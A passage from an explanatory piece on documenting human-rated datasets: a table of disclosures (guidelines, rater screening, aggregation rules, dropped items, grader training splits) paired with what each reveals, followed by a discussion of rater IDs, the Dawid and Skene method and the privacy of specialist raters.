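| The full guideline, form and examples, with version numbers | What the form left out, and when the rules changed |
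| Whose judgement the labels should record | Whether a disagreement is an error or a finding |
| How raters qualified, and how many failed or were removed | Whether screening narrowed the range of opinion |
| The rule for combining ratings | Whether a different rule would change the results |
| The dropped items, or at least their number and type | Which difficult cases are missing |
| Agreement before discussion, review and filtering | How much of the final agreement came from processing |
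| Which ratings trained each grader, and which tested it | Whether the grader's score is an independent check |

Without a lasting ID for each rater, nobody can run the Dawid and Skene method, identify an unusually strict rater or account for one person having rated hundreds of items. Most datasets don't include such IDs, so Pandita and colleagues could use only a few for their follow-up study.

Rater IDs also create a privacy risk. Even if a random code replaces the name, a colleague may be able to recognise a physician from a specialty, a country and a hundred written opinions. For small groups of specialists, the developer can publish how raters split on each item and share the records linked by ID only with researchers who agree not to identify anyone.
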